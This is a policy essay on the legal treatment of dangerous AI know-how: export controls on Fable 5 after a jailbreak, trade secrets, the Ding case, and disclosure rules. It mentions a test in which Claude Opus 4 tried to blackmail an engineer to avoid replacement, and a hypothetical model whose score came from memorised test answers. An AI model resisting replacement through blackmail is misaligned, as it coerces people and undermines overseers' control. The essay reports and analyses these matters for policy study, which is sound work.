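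Anthropic's account is the more specific of the two, but the company ran those comparisons itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter, according to the Reuters story *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* in the Miami Herald. The government does not seem to have published its own evaluation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's assessment of the risk, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said such assessments happen at the department's AI testing centre. Anthropic claims that researchers from the same centre tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

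Sacks and Anthropic were also partly answering different questions. Code that exploits a flaw is a weapon of a sort, even if other models could have written it. Anthropic was arguing about what the jailbreak added to the tools attackers already had, and on the published evidence it added very little. Still, officials could reasonably have treated a small jailbreak as a warning of a larger one. Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and Anthropic thought it likely that somebody would eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of them. The two sides should have argued about how soon that might happen and how much damage would follow, but neither published an estimate.

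### The provisions Lutnick cited

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

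The order was much broader than the second provision would suggest, covering Canadians and Danes as well as Russian intelligence officers. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but knows of no precedent for responding to that worry by requiring a licence for every foreigner.

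The first provision isn't tied to particular countries, but the department had apparently never used it before. In a letter dated 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process they believed the statute requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. But he was comparing "is informed" letters with ordinary licence applications, so his answer doesn't settle what the statute on emerging technologies requires.

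Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal authority plausible, since the EAR cover intangible technology and the bureau can act by letter, but found the facts unclear. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes a more confident case for the government. If officials believe that foreigners are about to obtain a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later. That is sensible as long as there is an export to stop, which depends on what Anthropic would have been exporting: the weights, the model's answers, or access to the running model.

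### Weights

Export law fits model weights best. Rozenshtein describes them as the actual technology item, and the Harvard Law Review essay agrees that giving a foreign person access to them is probably a release of technology. Sending the weights to another country would be an export in the ordinary sense.

Even so, the department would have had to explain its reasoning. Lutnick did not rely on the unenforced control number from the AI Diffusion Rule. Mayer Brown points out that information counts as "technology" only in relation to some other item, and that he never named one. The firm also observes that the word "models" in the definition dates from 1996 or earlier, well before models like Fable 5 existed.

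The larger problem is that Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights alone would have let the public keep using Fable 5 and restricted mainly Anthropic's foreign engineers. Rozenshtein warned that restricting those engineers could shut out some of the people needed to repair the safeguards and, in the long run, would make it harder for American AI companies to hire foreign talent. The 26 June letter only partly solved the first of these problems, because it let Anthropic's foreign staff regain access to Mythos 5 but not to Fable 5, the model with the reported jailbreak.

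### Dangerous answers

The department could instead have treated some of the model's answers as exports. An answer might count as technology if it contained the information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for breaking into computers. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers such answers. An American engineer who emailed the same instructions to a client abroad might need a licence, and it isn't obvious why instructions written by a machine should be treated differently. This theory also avoids the question of whether a release took place, because the user plainly receives the answer.

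But it would justify a much narrower order. Most of what people ask an AI model for, such as help with a spreadsheet, is unrelated to any controlled item, and an answer that only repeats published information is generally outside the EAR. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Lutnick restricted the models themselves, without mentioning individual outputs or saying which controlled items they would help someone build.

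To justify banning every foreign user because some answers are dangerous, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop those answers. The two sides disagreed on that factual question. The essay adds that answers nobody has asked for do not exist yet, and the bureau itself holds that potential access to technology is not a release.

Mayer Brown nevertheless thinks officials may have been targeting the models' offensive outputs, without meaning to claim authority over AI models in general. If so, the order is a less alarming precedent for companies whose models do ordinary tasks such as summarising contracts.

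### Access to the running model

The order only makes sense as a control on access, because access is what Anthropic's customers had. The legal argument was weakest on this point, because a deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and someone who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its weights, source code or design.

The bureau had already treated cloud computing, in which customers run programs on somebody else's machines, as a service outside the EAR. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it took the view that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on those opinions and that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. The bureau also explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, because a glance may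 reveal nothing about the technology inside.

The Harvard Law Review essay also makes a comparison with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Both the essay and Mayer Brown doubt that the department already had power over remote access. The firm cites the Remote Access Security Act, reasoning that Congress would hardly need to grant a power the department already had. This supports their view but doesn't settle the question, because legislators sometimes write a power into law to end a dispute over whether it already exists.

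According to the essay, the department will probably reply that distillation could give a foreign laboratory much of a model's ability without the weights, so access amounts to a slow release of the technology. This argument would be awkward for Anthropic, which has frequently warned that foreign laboratories such as the Chinese AI company DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way.

The essay answers that people can also extract source code from object code with enough effort, and the EAR do not treat that possibility as a release. Distillation is more than a theoretical possibility if Anthropic is right that it is already happening, but a laboratory that distils a model gets a new model with different weights. It learns what the original can do, but not necessarily how Anthropic built it. Distillation also takes a massive number of questions, so it doesn't justify requiring a licence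 for a single question from a nurse in Toronto. It would support limits on bulk use, or an order against particular laboratories. It also has very little to do with the jailbreak that started the dispute, because a laboratory can distil a model's ordinary, permitted answers.

Anthropic might have had another defence, because the EAR exclude published software. According to the essay, the company could plausibly have claimed that exclusion because Fable 5 was so widely available. This looks doubtful, since hundreds of millions of people could use the model but none of them could download it and pass it on.

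Other laws would not have served the government much better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so sanctions law can evidently cover remote access. However, the statute behind those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The essay also considers a 2019 emergency order on information technology, but the White House designed it for imports from foreign adversaries, not exports to everyone.

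### The Legion lawsuit

A customer challenged the order in court before Anthropic did. Legion LegalTech, a small San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The company used Fable 5 to build its product, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* quotes the company's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because competitors would get ahead while it waited.

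Legion asked a judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary order blocking its enforcement in the meantime. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and also invoked the protection for informational materials. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told Bloomberg he was worried about the precedent, asking, "Who's to say they can't do this any other time against another company" (*AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, as carried by Business Standard).

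Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling on its claims appears to have followed. Judges ordinarily dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists. Legion could reply that the dispute isn't over because Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, but that argument would be hard to win. The department has therefore neither won nor lost on its theory, and could use it again.

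### A worry about misuse and a rule about nationality

Sacks and Lutnick gave different reasons for the order. Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence, a traditional concern of export control and an example of what Bostrom called enemy hazard. Sacks described a cyber weapon that would be dangerous in anyone's hands. His concern falls under information hazard, although much of the danger lay in a working tool rather than in any particular fact. The model is also dual-use in the misuse sense, since it helps people who repair software too.

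The way the dispute ended suggests that misuse was the main concern. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also makes the model refuse harmless programming requests more often. The filter doesn't depend on where a user comes from, and none of the commitments that Lutnick listed concerned nationality. If the problem had been that Russians could use Fable 5, that problem would have remained after 1 July, when Anthropic made the model available worldwide again.

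Officials probably used a nationality rule because they had no law against misuse to apply. They could not classify a model that Anthropic had built for itself, and President Trump's June order on AI and cybersecurity expressly created no licensing system. Export law let them impose a requirement immediately, without a public process, and with criminal penalties for violations. Just Security suggests that the department may have no alternative to private, one-off directives unless the government is willing to consider broader AI safety rules.

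But export law applied to the wrong people for this purpose. Under the order's terms, an American criminal in Ohio could have kept using Fable 5, while Legion's programmers in Canada could not. The order stopped the criminal only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. A company that checked its customers' passports could have complied without cutting off any American users. It is unclear whether officials expected the total shutdown.

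Some observers suspected a different motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order. But officials were not worried about Anthropic alone, since OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in late June at the government's request. The difference in treatment is still striking, because Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request.

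The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the directive the mandatory preclearance regime that the June executive order had disclaimed. Kessler's testimony partly supports this view. S&P Global reported that when a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

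Officials could have written a more even-handed export rule. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control on any model that has them, using an existing holding category in the EAR. Developers would then know which models were covered, but the rule would still apply only to foreigners. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could obtain it. These criteria concern misuse directly and don't depend on the attacker's nationality. However, the scale would be voluntary and would give officials no power to withdraw a model. Anthropic wants Congress to provide that power through a transparent process with published standards.

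## When is know-how a trade secret, and when is secrecy about safety?

Trade secret protection does not require an official's decision, so a company can use it for much AI research that no security rule covers.

### The American and European tests

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets an owner sue in federal court when somebody takes a trade secret. It uses the federal definition, which requires that the information be secret, have value because it is secret, and be reasonably protected. Under the U.S. Code, the value may be "actual or potential", so the company with the flaw-finding method would not have to show that it had already earned anything from the method.

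The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, sets almost the same three conditions. Under the directive, information is secret if it is not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. For the flaw-finding method, those people would be AI and security researchers. If researchers at rival laboratories already use the method, it isn't a secret, even if the public has never heard of it.

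Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction, facts that an employee memorised at work may count as trade secrets. An engineer who resigns and describes a memorised method to a new employer could therefore be liable without having copied anything. Engineers may still use their general skill in any job. In AI research, that skill can be hard to separate from trade secrets, because much of it consists of knowing which experiments have already failed.

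Unlike a patent, a trade secret does not give its owner the right to stop everyone else from using the same idea. The owner can act only against people who obtained or disclosed it wrongfully, for example by theft, bribery or breaking a promise of confidentiality. Independent discovery and reverse engineering are lawful, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1839*. If a laboratory discovered a company's secret method through its own experiments, it could use, sell or publish the method. Publication would also end the company's trade secret protection.

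Reverse engineering means examining a product to learn how it works. According to *Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of an American Bar Association handbook, every state's trade secret law permits it, even when the maker used trade secrets to build the product. The EU directive also lets people take apart a product that is on the market. It is less clear whether distillation is lawful reverse engineering, because developers' terms of use often forbid it.

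Under the directive, as before an American jury, the harm a method could do to the public does not affect whether it is a trade secret. Proving in court that the company's method could shut down hospitals would not make it one, and the company would not lose its protection if a rival proved the method harmless.

In trade secret law, harm matters only as a possible excuse for disclosing a secret. The EU directive protects someone who reveals a secret to expose misconduct or illegal activity, if they act to protect the general public interest. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who report a suspected violation of law in confidence to an official or a lawyer, so it is little help to an employee who thinks a legal model is too dangerous.

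California has partly closed this gap for AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) stops developers of the most advanced models from silencing certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Employees can report concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but the bill does not mention newspapers. A California Assembly analysis notes that legislators removed contractors from these protections.

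### The Ding case

US law treats the theft of a trade secret as a national security matter when a foreign government stands to gain. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes that use the same definition of a trade secret. For ordinary theft, the thief must intend to benefit someone other than the owner. For economic espionage, the thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent that works for one.

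*United States v. Linwei Ding* tested the difference on AI technology. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described the supercomputers Google uses to train and run AI models, including its custom chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The department did not list any model's weights among the stolen secrets.

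While he still worked for Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentions experience with Google's computing platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also alleged that an intern used Ding's identity card at Google to make it look as if Ding was in the office while he was in China.

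Prosecutors charged him with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of trade secret. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026 after three hours of deliberation. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

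On 20 August, less than seven months after Ding was convicted, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts, ruling that prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government. In June, Chhabria had refused to acquit Ding outright or order a new trial but had put off deciding that question, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

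The difficulty was largely timing. The judge was considering what Ding had intended during the uploads, which ended in April 2023. Ding didn't apply to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai until late 2023, when he wrote that he planned to help China reach an international level of computing power. In Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*, Judge Chhabria says it is very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October.

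The theft convictions stood, so the same documents and uploads that had supported an espionage conviction in January supported only a theft conviction in August. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that a commercial recipient in China is not the government of China. Prosecutors had argued that Ding also meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government, but the judge found the evidence insufficient.

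Courts have described the link to a foreign government in different ways. A comment on the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, another model jury instruction, recommends using it when there is evidence of intelligence activity that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated. In *U.S. v. Zheng* (2024), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that prosecutors need not prove such sponsorship. That ruling might not have saved the charges against Ding, because prosecutors must still prove what the defendant intended or knew.

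On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay about $189,000 in restitution and a fine, which NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives as $25,000 but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives as $2,500. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The sentence was still far below the maximum of ten years for each theft count and 15 years for each espionage count.

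Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges. In October the State Department also sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, along with a start-up incubator that had invested in it and three companies linked to the incubator. The department accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in, or benefiting from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The sanctions let the department treat the theft as a foreign policy matter without first proving to a jury that Ding had meant to help the Chinese state.

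Under export law, Google could have explained its chips to Ding without making a deemed export, even if the technology needed a licence for China, because he had been a lawful permanent resident of the United States since 2021. Trade secret law, which applies to Americans and foreigners alike, protected Google against him.

American officials feared that the stolen designs would help China gain computing power and catch up in AI, which fits Bostrom's enemy hazard. Google stood to lose an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft. Plans for a network card could not be used to hurt patients directly, as a method for attacking hospitals could.

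### OpenAI's two reasons for withholding GPT-4's details

Prosecutors had to prove whom Ding meant to benefit, but nobody has to prove why a company withholds its own research. The company may give several reasons at once.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, omitted the model's size and design, as well as the hardware, amount of computation, data and method used to train it. It cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. OpenAI had disclosed much more in 2020, when its paper on GPT-3 gave the number of weights and the main sources of training data.

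The report did not say how much each reason counted. In an interview with The Verge that month, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, but that he expected this to change as models grew more powerful.

OpenAI withheld its methods for building GPT-4 but published a good deal about the model's dangers, including some of its safety results. The GPT-4 technical report came with a system card, a document about a model's risks and safeguards, which gave examples of harmful answers from an early version of the model.

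Leading developers still broadly follow that division in 2026. Their system cards typically report how a model did in tests of dangerous abilities, how well its safeguards worked and what outside evaluators contributed. Some of the results are embarrassing, such as a test in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) in which the model, placed in a fictional scenario, tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. But the cards generally leave out the number of weights, the model's detailed design and the full training recipe. They also tend to omit the exact questions in tests about weapons, where the safety reason for secrecy is much clearer.

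California now requires some of this disclosure. SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new frontier model, developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue, must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They can publish this information in a system card. SB 53 does not require them to reveal the model's design or training method, though a separate California law requires documentation about training data.

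### How can outsiders tell the motives apart?

Outsiders can't read a company's mind, but they can check whether it withholds what a company worried about safety would withhold.

One sign of a company's motive is whether it would show the material to an independent evaluator. A company that fears criminals will misuse the flaw-finding method has good reason to let a trustworthy expert examine it, since the expert may notice a danger or a remedy that the company missed. Competition is a weak excuse for refusing, because an evaluator can sign a confidentiality agreement, and sharing a trade secret under one does not normally end its protection. But agreeing is weaker evidence of motive than refusing, because a company that cares only about its rivals could also agree, and might want the good publicity. A company can also have an honest reason to refuse, for instance when the evaluator's computers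 are easier to break into than its own.

It also matters whether the company withholds safety results along with its methods. Suppose its model refuses dangerous requests in most tests but fails when users write in Welsh. Publishing the exact prompts could help attackers, so the company might reasonably withhold them. The overall failure rate would help customers and regulators much more than attackers. If the company hides that too, it is probably protecting its reputation. An exception is when the result would alert attackers to an unfixed weakness, but the company could then publish it after fixing the problem.

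The same reasoning applies to safety techniques. A developer that discovers a better way to make models refuse dangerous requests has a safety reason to share it with competitors, whose models can also hurt people. Keeping the technique secret looks like a commercial choice unless describing it would help attackers get around it.

Finally, secrecy for safety should end when the risk does. Security researchers commonly keep a software flaw quiet while the maker repairs it, then publish the details. The owner of a trade secret, by contrast, may keep it for as long as it stays secret and valuable. If every criminal could already download a free model that finds flaws as well as the company's, the danger would no longer justify hiding the company's method, although the method might still be worth money. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has a similar limit. It excludes risks from information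 in a model's answers that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 gets a mixed result on these tests. In the technical report, OpenAI promised further details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness, and it disclosed some unflattering results in the system card. But it appears never to have published the model's size or training method. Anyone can now download models that outperform GPT-4, so fear of what people could do with it no longer explains the secrecy. OpenAI could reply that it still uses some of the same methods in stronger models, which is plausible, but a company protecting a trade secret would say the same.

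A developer might object that the whole exercise assumes it must have one real motive. A pharmacist locks up morphine both because it is expensive and because people could die from it, and the first reason doesn't make the second a pretence. Similarly, a thief who copied the weights of a dangerous model would take an asset that was very expensive to produce, and could then run it without the developer's filters. The developer can sincerely want to prevent both the theft and the misuse.

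This objection is right about motives, so a commercial benefit is not evidence of bad faith. But it doesn't show that safety justifies all of the secrecy. The pharmacist's concern for safety explains the lock on the cabinet, but it would not explain a refusal to tell the health inspector how much morphine was inside. The tests help find secrecy like that refusal, which would have to rest on the commercial reason alone. A regulator can often satisfy a commercial objection by promising confidentiality. If the material is dangerous, the regulator must also be able to protect it from theft.

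### Redaction rules in California and Europe

SB 53 deals with the overlap between trade secrecy and safety by listing them as separate grounds for redaction. A developer may redact the documents that the bill requires it to publish where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

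A developer that removes a paragraph about how it tests whether its model can help with biological weapons can therefore cite public safety. If it removes a supplier's name, it will probably have to cite trade secrecy. One passage can qualify on both grounds, and the bill doesn't force the developer to choose. The developer must still justify the redaction, which gives readers a claim they can examine. The GPT-4 report, by contrast, gave one pair of reasons for a whole list of omissions.

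The bill also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company might break that rule if it blacked out a passage only to hinder a rival but told readers it was protecting the public. It would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis.

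A developer has to explain a redaction only as far as the reason for it "permits", and that exception could be large. The developer could say that any real explanation would give something away, and the public could not check. The redaction rule doesn't require the developer to send the unredacted document to anyone, so accuracy depends mostly on the chance that the attorney general will investigate within five years.

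California officials receive some information that the public does not. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made those assessments public, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, usually within 15 days. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), officials who want to pass an incident report to legislators or other agencies must first consider the same four concerns: trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

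The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, relies more on the regulator. Signatories that develop the most capable models publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, without publicly justifying each removal. But they must give the European Commission's AI Office the full documents, except for redactions that national security laws require. European officials can therefore compare what a developer removed with its reasons for removing it. Californians get an explanation of each redaction but usually cannot check it.

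## How do the five categories treat the same finding?

The five categories can differ in how they treat a finding or its parts, such as the method and the files it produced. In an invented example under US law, a private company discovers a cheap training method that raises its model's success rate at finding software flaws from 20 to 60 per cent on an internal test. The company paid for the work with its own money, has no government contract, has not applied for a patent and has told nobody outside the company.

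The company now holds five items: the knowledge that such a method exists, the recipe, the new weights, the test score, and a list of unpatched flaws that the model found in other firms' software. A government laboratory then tests the model and writes a report, the sixth item.

None of the six counts as dual-use research of concern (DURC), because both the 2024 definition and the policy that replaced it in 2026 cover only the life sciences.

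### The news, the recipe and the weights

The bare news is an idea hazard. Its most useful detail may be that the method is cheap, because poorer laboratories would learn that they could afford such a model too. An ordinary thief couldn't use the news. It may also be a trade secret while the company keeps quiet, since a rival who knew that a cheap method worked could stop spending money on expensive ones. If the chief executive boasts about it at a public event, the news loses that protection, though the recipe is still protected. Export control is unlikely to apply, because the news doesn't explain how to develop anything. Officials can't classify any of the company's five items, because the White House's Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

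The recipe is the clearest trade secret of the six. It is also a data hazard, though misusing it requires a model and the computing power to train it.

Export law is harder to apply to the recipe. The entry on "intrusion software" probably matters only if the same training also teaches the model to write working attacks. Even then, the company's lawyers could argue that the recipe is used to develop a model, and that only the model is used to develop attacks.

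If the entry does apply, the company needs a licence to send the recipe anywhere except Canada, unless an exception is available, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes a broad exception in its *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022). Companies can generally send such technology without a licence to banks, insurers and hospitals outside embargoed countries, and to most other private customers outside certain countries of concern. The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the technology to interfere with a computer system without its owner's permission. The rule therefore takes misuse into account, but only when the technology is going abroad or to a foreign person.

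The weights are a trade secret too. They don't fit Bostrom's definition of an information hazard well, but they are more immediately dangerous than the recipe, because a thief could use them without training a model.

The unenforced licence requirement for certain closed weights, under control number 4E091, no longer exists. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, and the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this removed 4E091 on 19 November.

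The company still can't assume it may send the weights anywhere it likes. An older entry covers software "specially designed or modified" to generate intrusion software, and a model trained mainly to write attacks might fit it. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement by letter, as it did on Anthropic in June, although Mayer Brown calls the department's claim of authority over an AI model novel.

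The November rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. That wouldn't prevent the theft of the company's weights, but it might make it harder for a thief in Shanghai to run the model on a large scale.

### The score, the flaws and the government's report

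The test score shows how well the method works but not how to copy it, so export control probably doesn't apply. The score could be a trade secret until the company announces it, and most companies would want to announce a score like this one.

The score's hazard depends partly on who uses the model. Suppose a hospital's program has three flaws, and the model has the same independent chance of finding each. An attacker usually needs only one, and the chance of finding at least one rises from about 49 per cent with the old model to about 94 per cent with the new one. A defender wants to find all three, and the chance of that rises from under 1 per cent to about 22 per cent. The method helps both, but the attacker is still much more likely to succeed in a single run. The defender's main advantage is being able to run the model many times before releasing the program.

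The list of unrepaired flaws is the most urgent hazard, because a criminal could use it immediately without any AI model. Its danger may also end soonest, since each entry becomes less useful as software makers release a fix and customers install it. The list could also be a trade secret, because the legal definition includes compilations and some buyers pay for unrepaired flaws.

The company has no good reason under export law to withhold the list from a foreign software maker, because reporting flaws is exempt. According to the notice of the 2021 cyber rule on govinfo, comments on the first U.S. proposal led the United States to renegotiate the controls in 2016 and 2017 within the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries on arms and dual-use goods. This produced the exemption, as the revised text excluded from the controls exchanges for disclosing vulnerabilities and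 responding to attacks.

The cyber controls can cover unpublished instructions for developing an attack program, but BIS says they do not cover the finished program. If the company's model had written a working attack for every flaw on the list, they would not cover those attacks. The arms rules might, because BIS warns that offensive military exploits may count as defence articles.

Only the government's report could meet the four conditions for classification. Classifying the report would not classify the score that the company measured independently. But if the company's engineers learned from the report that the model was especially good at attacking water systems, they could not share that result.

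The report may also contain a trade secret. If the company explained its recipe to the evaluators in confidence, the recipe can remain a trade secret even when it appears in a government document. Officials may also refuse to publish a report they have decided not to classify. A reader who learns only that the report is unavailable cannot tell whether it contains classified information, a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

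### Why the answers differ

The categories have different triggers and end in different ways.

| | Information hazard | DURC (2024 definition, now replaced) | Classified information | Export-controlled technology | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Spreading true information could cause harm or help someone cause it | Listed life-sciences work whose results someone could directly misuse | An official's decision that meets four conditions (nuclear data needs no decision) | Technology on a list, or named in an official letter, goes abroad or to a foreign person | Secrecy, value from secrecy and reasonable precautions |
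| **Who decides** | Anyone can make the claim | The institution and the funding agency | An official with written authority | Officials write the rules and exporters apply them | The owner, then a court if the owner sues |
| **Who is bound** | Nobody | Institutions that take federal money | People with authorised access, and others under separate laws | Anyone who exports or releases the technology | People who obtain, use or disclose it wrongfully |
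| **Does truth matter?** | Yes | Indirectly, because reviewers judge expected results | No | Indirectly, because useless instructions may not meet the definition | No, because knowing that a method fails can be valuable |
| **Does harm matter?** | Yes, any harm | Yes, if significant and foreseeable | Yes, to national security | Mainly when officials write the lists | No |
| **What ends the status** | Spreading the information no longer creates a risk | Reviewers find that the work no longer fits | Declassification | Publication, with exceptions, or removal from the list | People in the field generally know the information |
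| **Penalty** | None | Loss of federal money | Loss of access or employment, and prosecution under separate laws | Fines, and prison for wilful violations | Damages and court orders, and prison for theft |

The penalties are also based on different things. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a court can award a trade secret's owner its losses and the thief's gains. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount, so an award of $5 million could become $15 million. Because the calculation starts from commercial loss, a gang that stole the recipe and used it to shut down a hospital might owe the company very little under this law if the company had lost no business. The hospital would need a different law to recover anything.

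### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the company posts everything online, including the government's classified report. Trade secrecy ends for the company's own items once competitors generally know them, and most export control ends too. Export control could still apply to the weights, because the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* requires release "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The weights might not count as published if the company let anyone download them but made each user promise not to pass them on.

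The report stays classified, and whoever posted it may face prosecution. Posting it also does not exempt its technical contents from export control, because the exclusion covers only unclassified technology.

The hazard changes differently for each item. The bare news no longer matters much, because everyone who cares has heard it. The flaw list is most dangerous in the first days, before software makers have repaired anything. The weights remain dangerous for longer, because the company can't recall the copies. A second website hosting the same files probably adds little danger, but a newspaper article that picks out the ten flaws most useful against hospitals could add a lot. The article would be an attention hazard even though every fact in it was already public.

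Now suppose that the company has published nothing and finds that its method doesn't work. The training examples included the test programs with their flaws marked, so the model had memorised the answers. On new programs it still finds only 20 per cent of the flaws. The claim that the method triples a model's success is false, so it is not an information hazard under Bostrom's definition. The claim could still hurt people, for example if a hospital trusted the model and dismissed its human testers. The flaw list remains an information hazard as long as the flaws on it are real.

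The recipe could remain a trade secret, because knowing that it fails would save a rival money. Export control becomes harder to justify, since instructions that don't work are hardly "required" for a controlled purpose. The government's report stays classified whether or not the evaluators noticed the mistake, and if they missed it, an adversary might want to know that.

If the method works after all, a foreign group might discover it independently. The company then has no trade secret claim against the group, though both can keep the method as a trade secret while it stays unpublished. The group's discovery doesn't automatically release the company's own copy from export control, so the company might need a licence to explain the method to a foreign engineer who could learn it from the group without one.

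The independent discovery does change the case for withholding the recipe. Secrecy now keeps it from fewer people, and the company has evidence that others can find it too. If the foreign group is likely to publish in six months, the company's silence keeps the method from the public for at most six months, and the company could use that time to help software makers repair the flaws. If the group works for an army that will never publish, silence may mainly keep the method from defenders. The company needs to know who else has the method before it can judge the hazard, but none of the legal tests requires it to find out.

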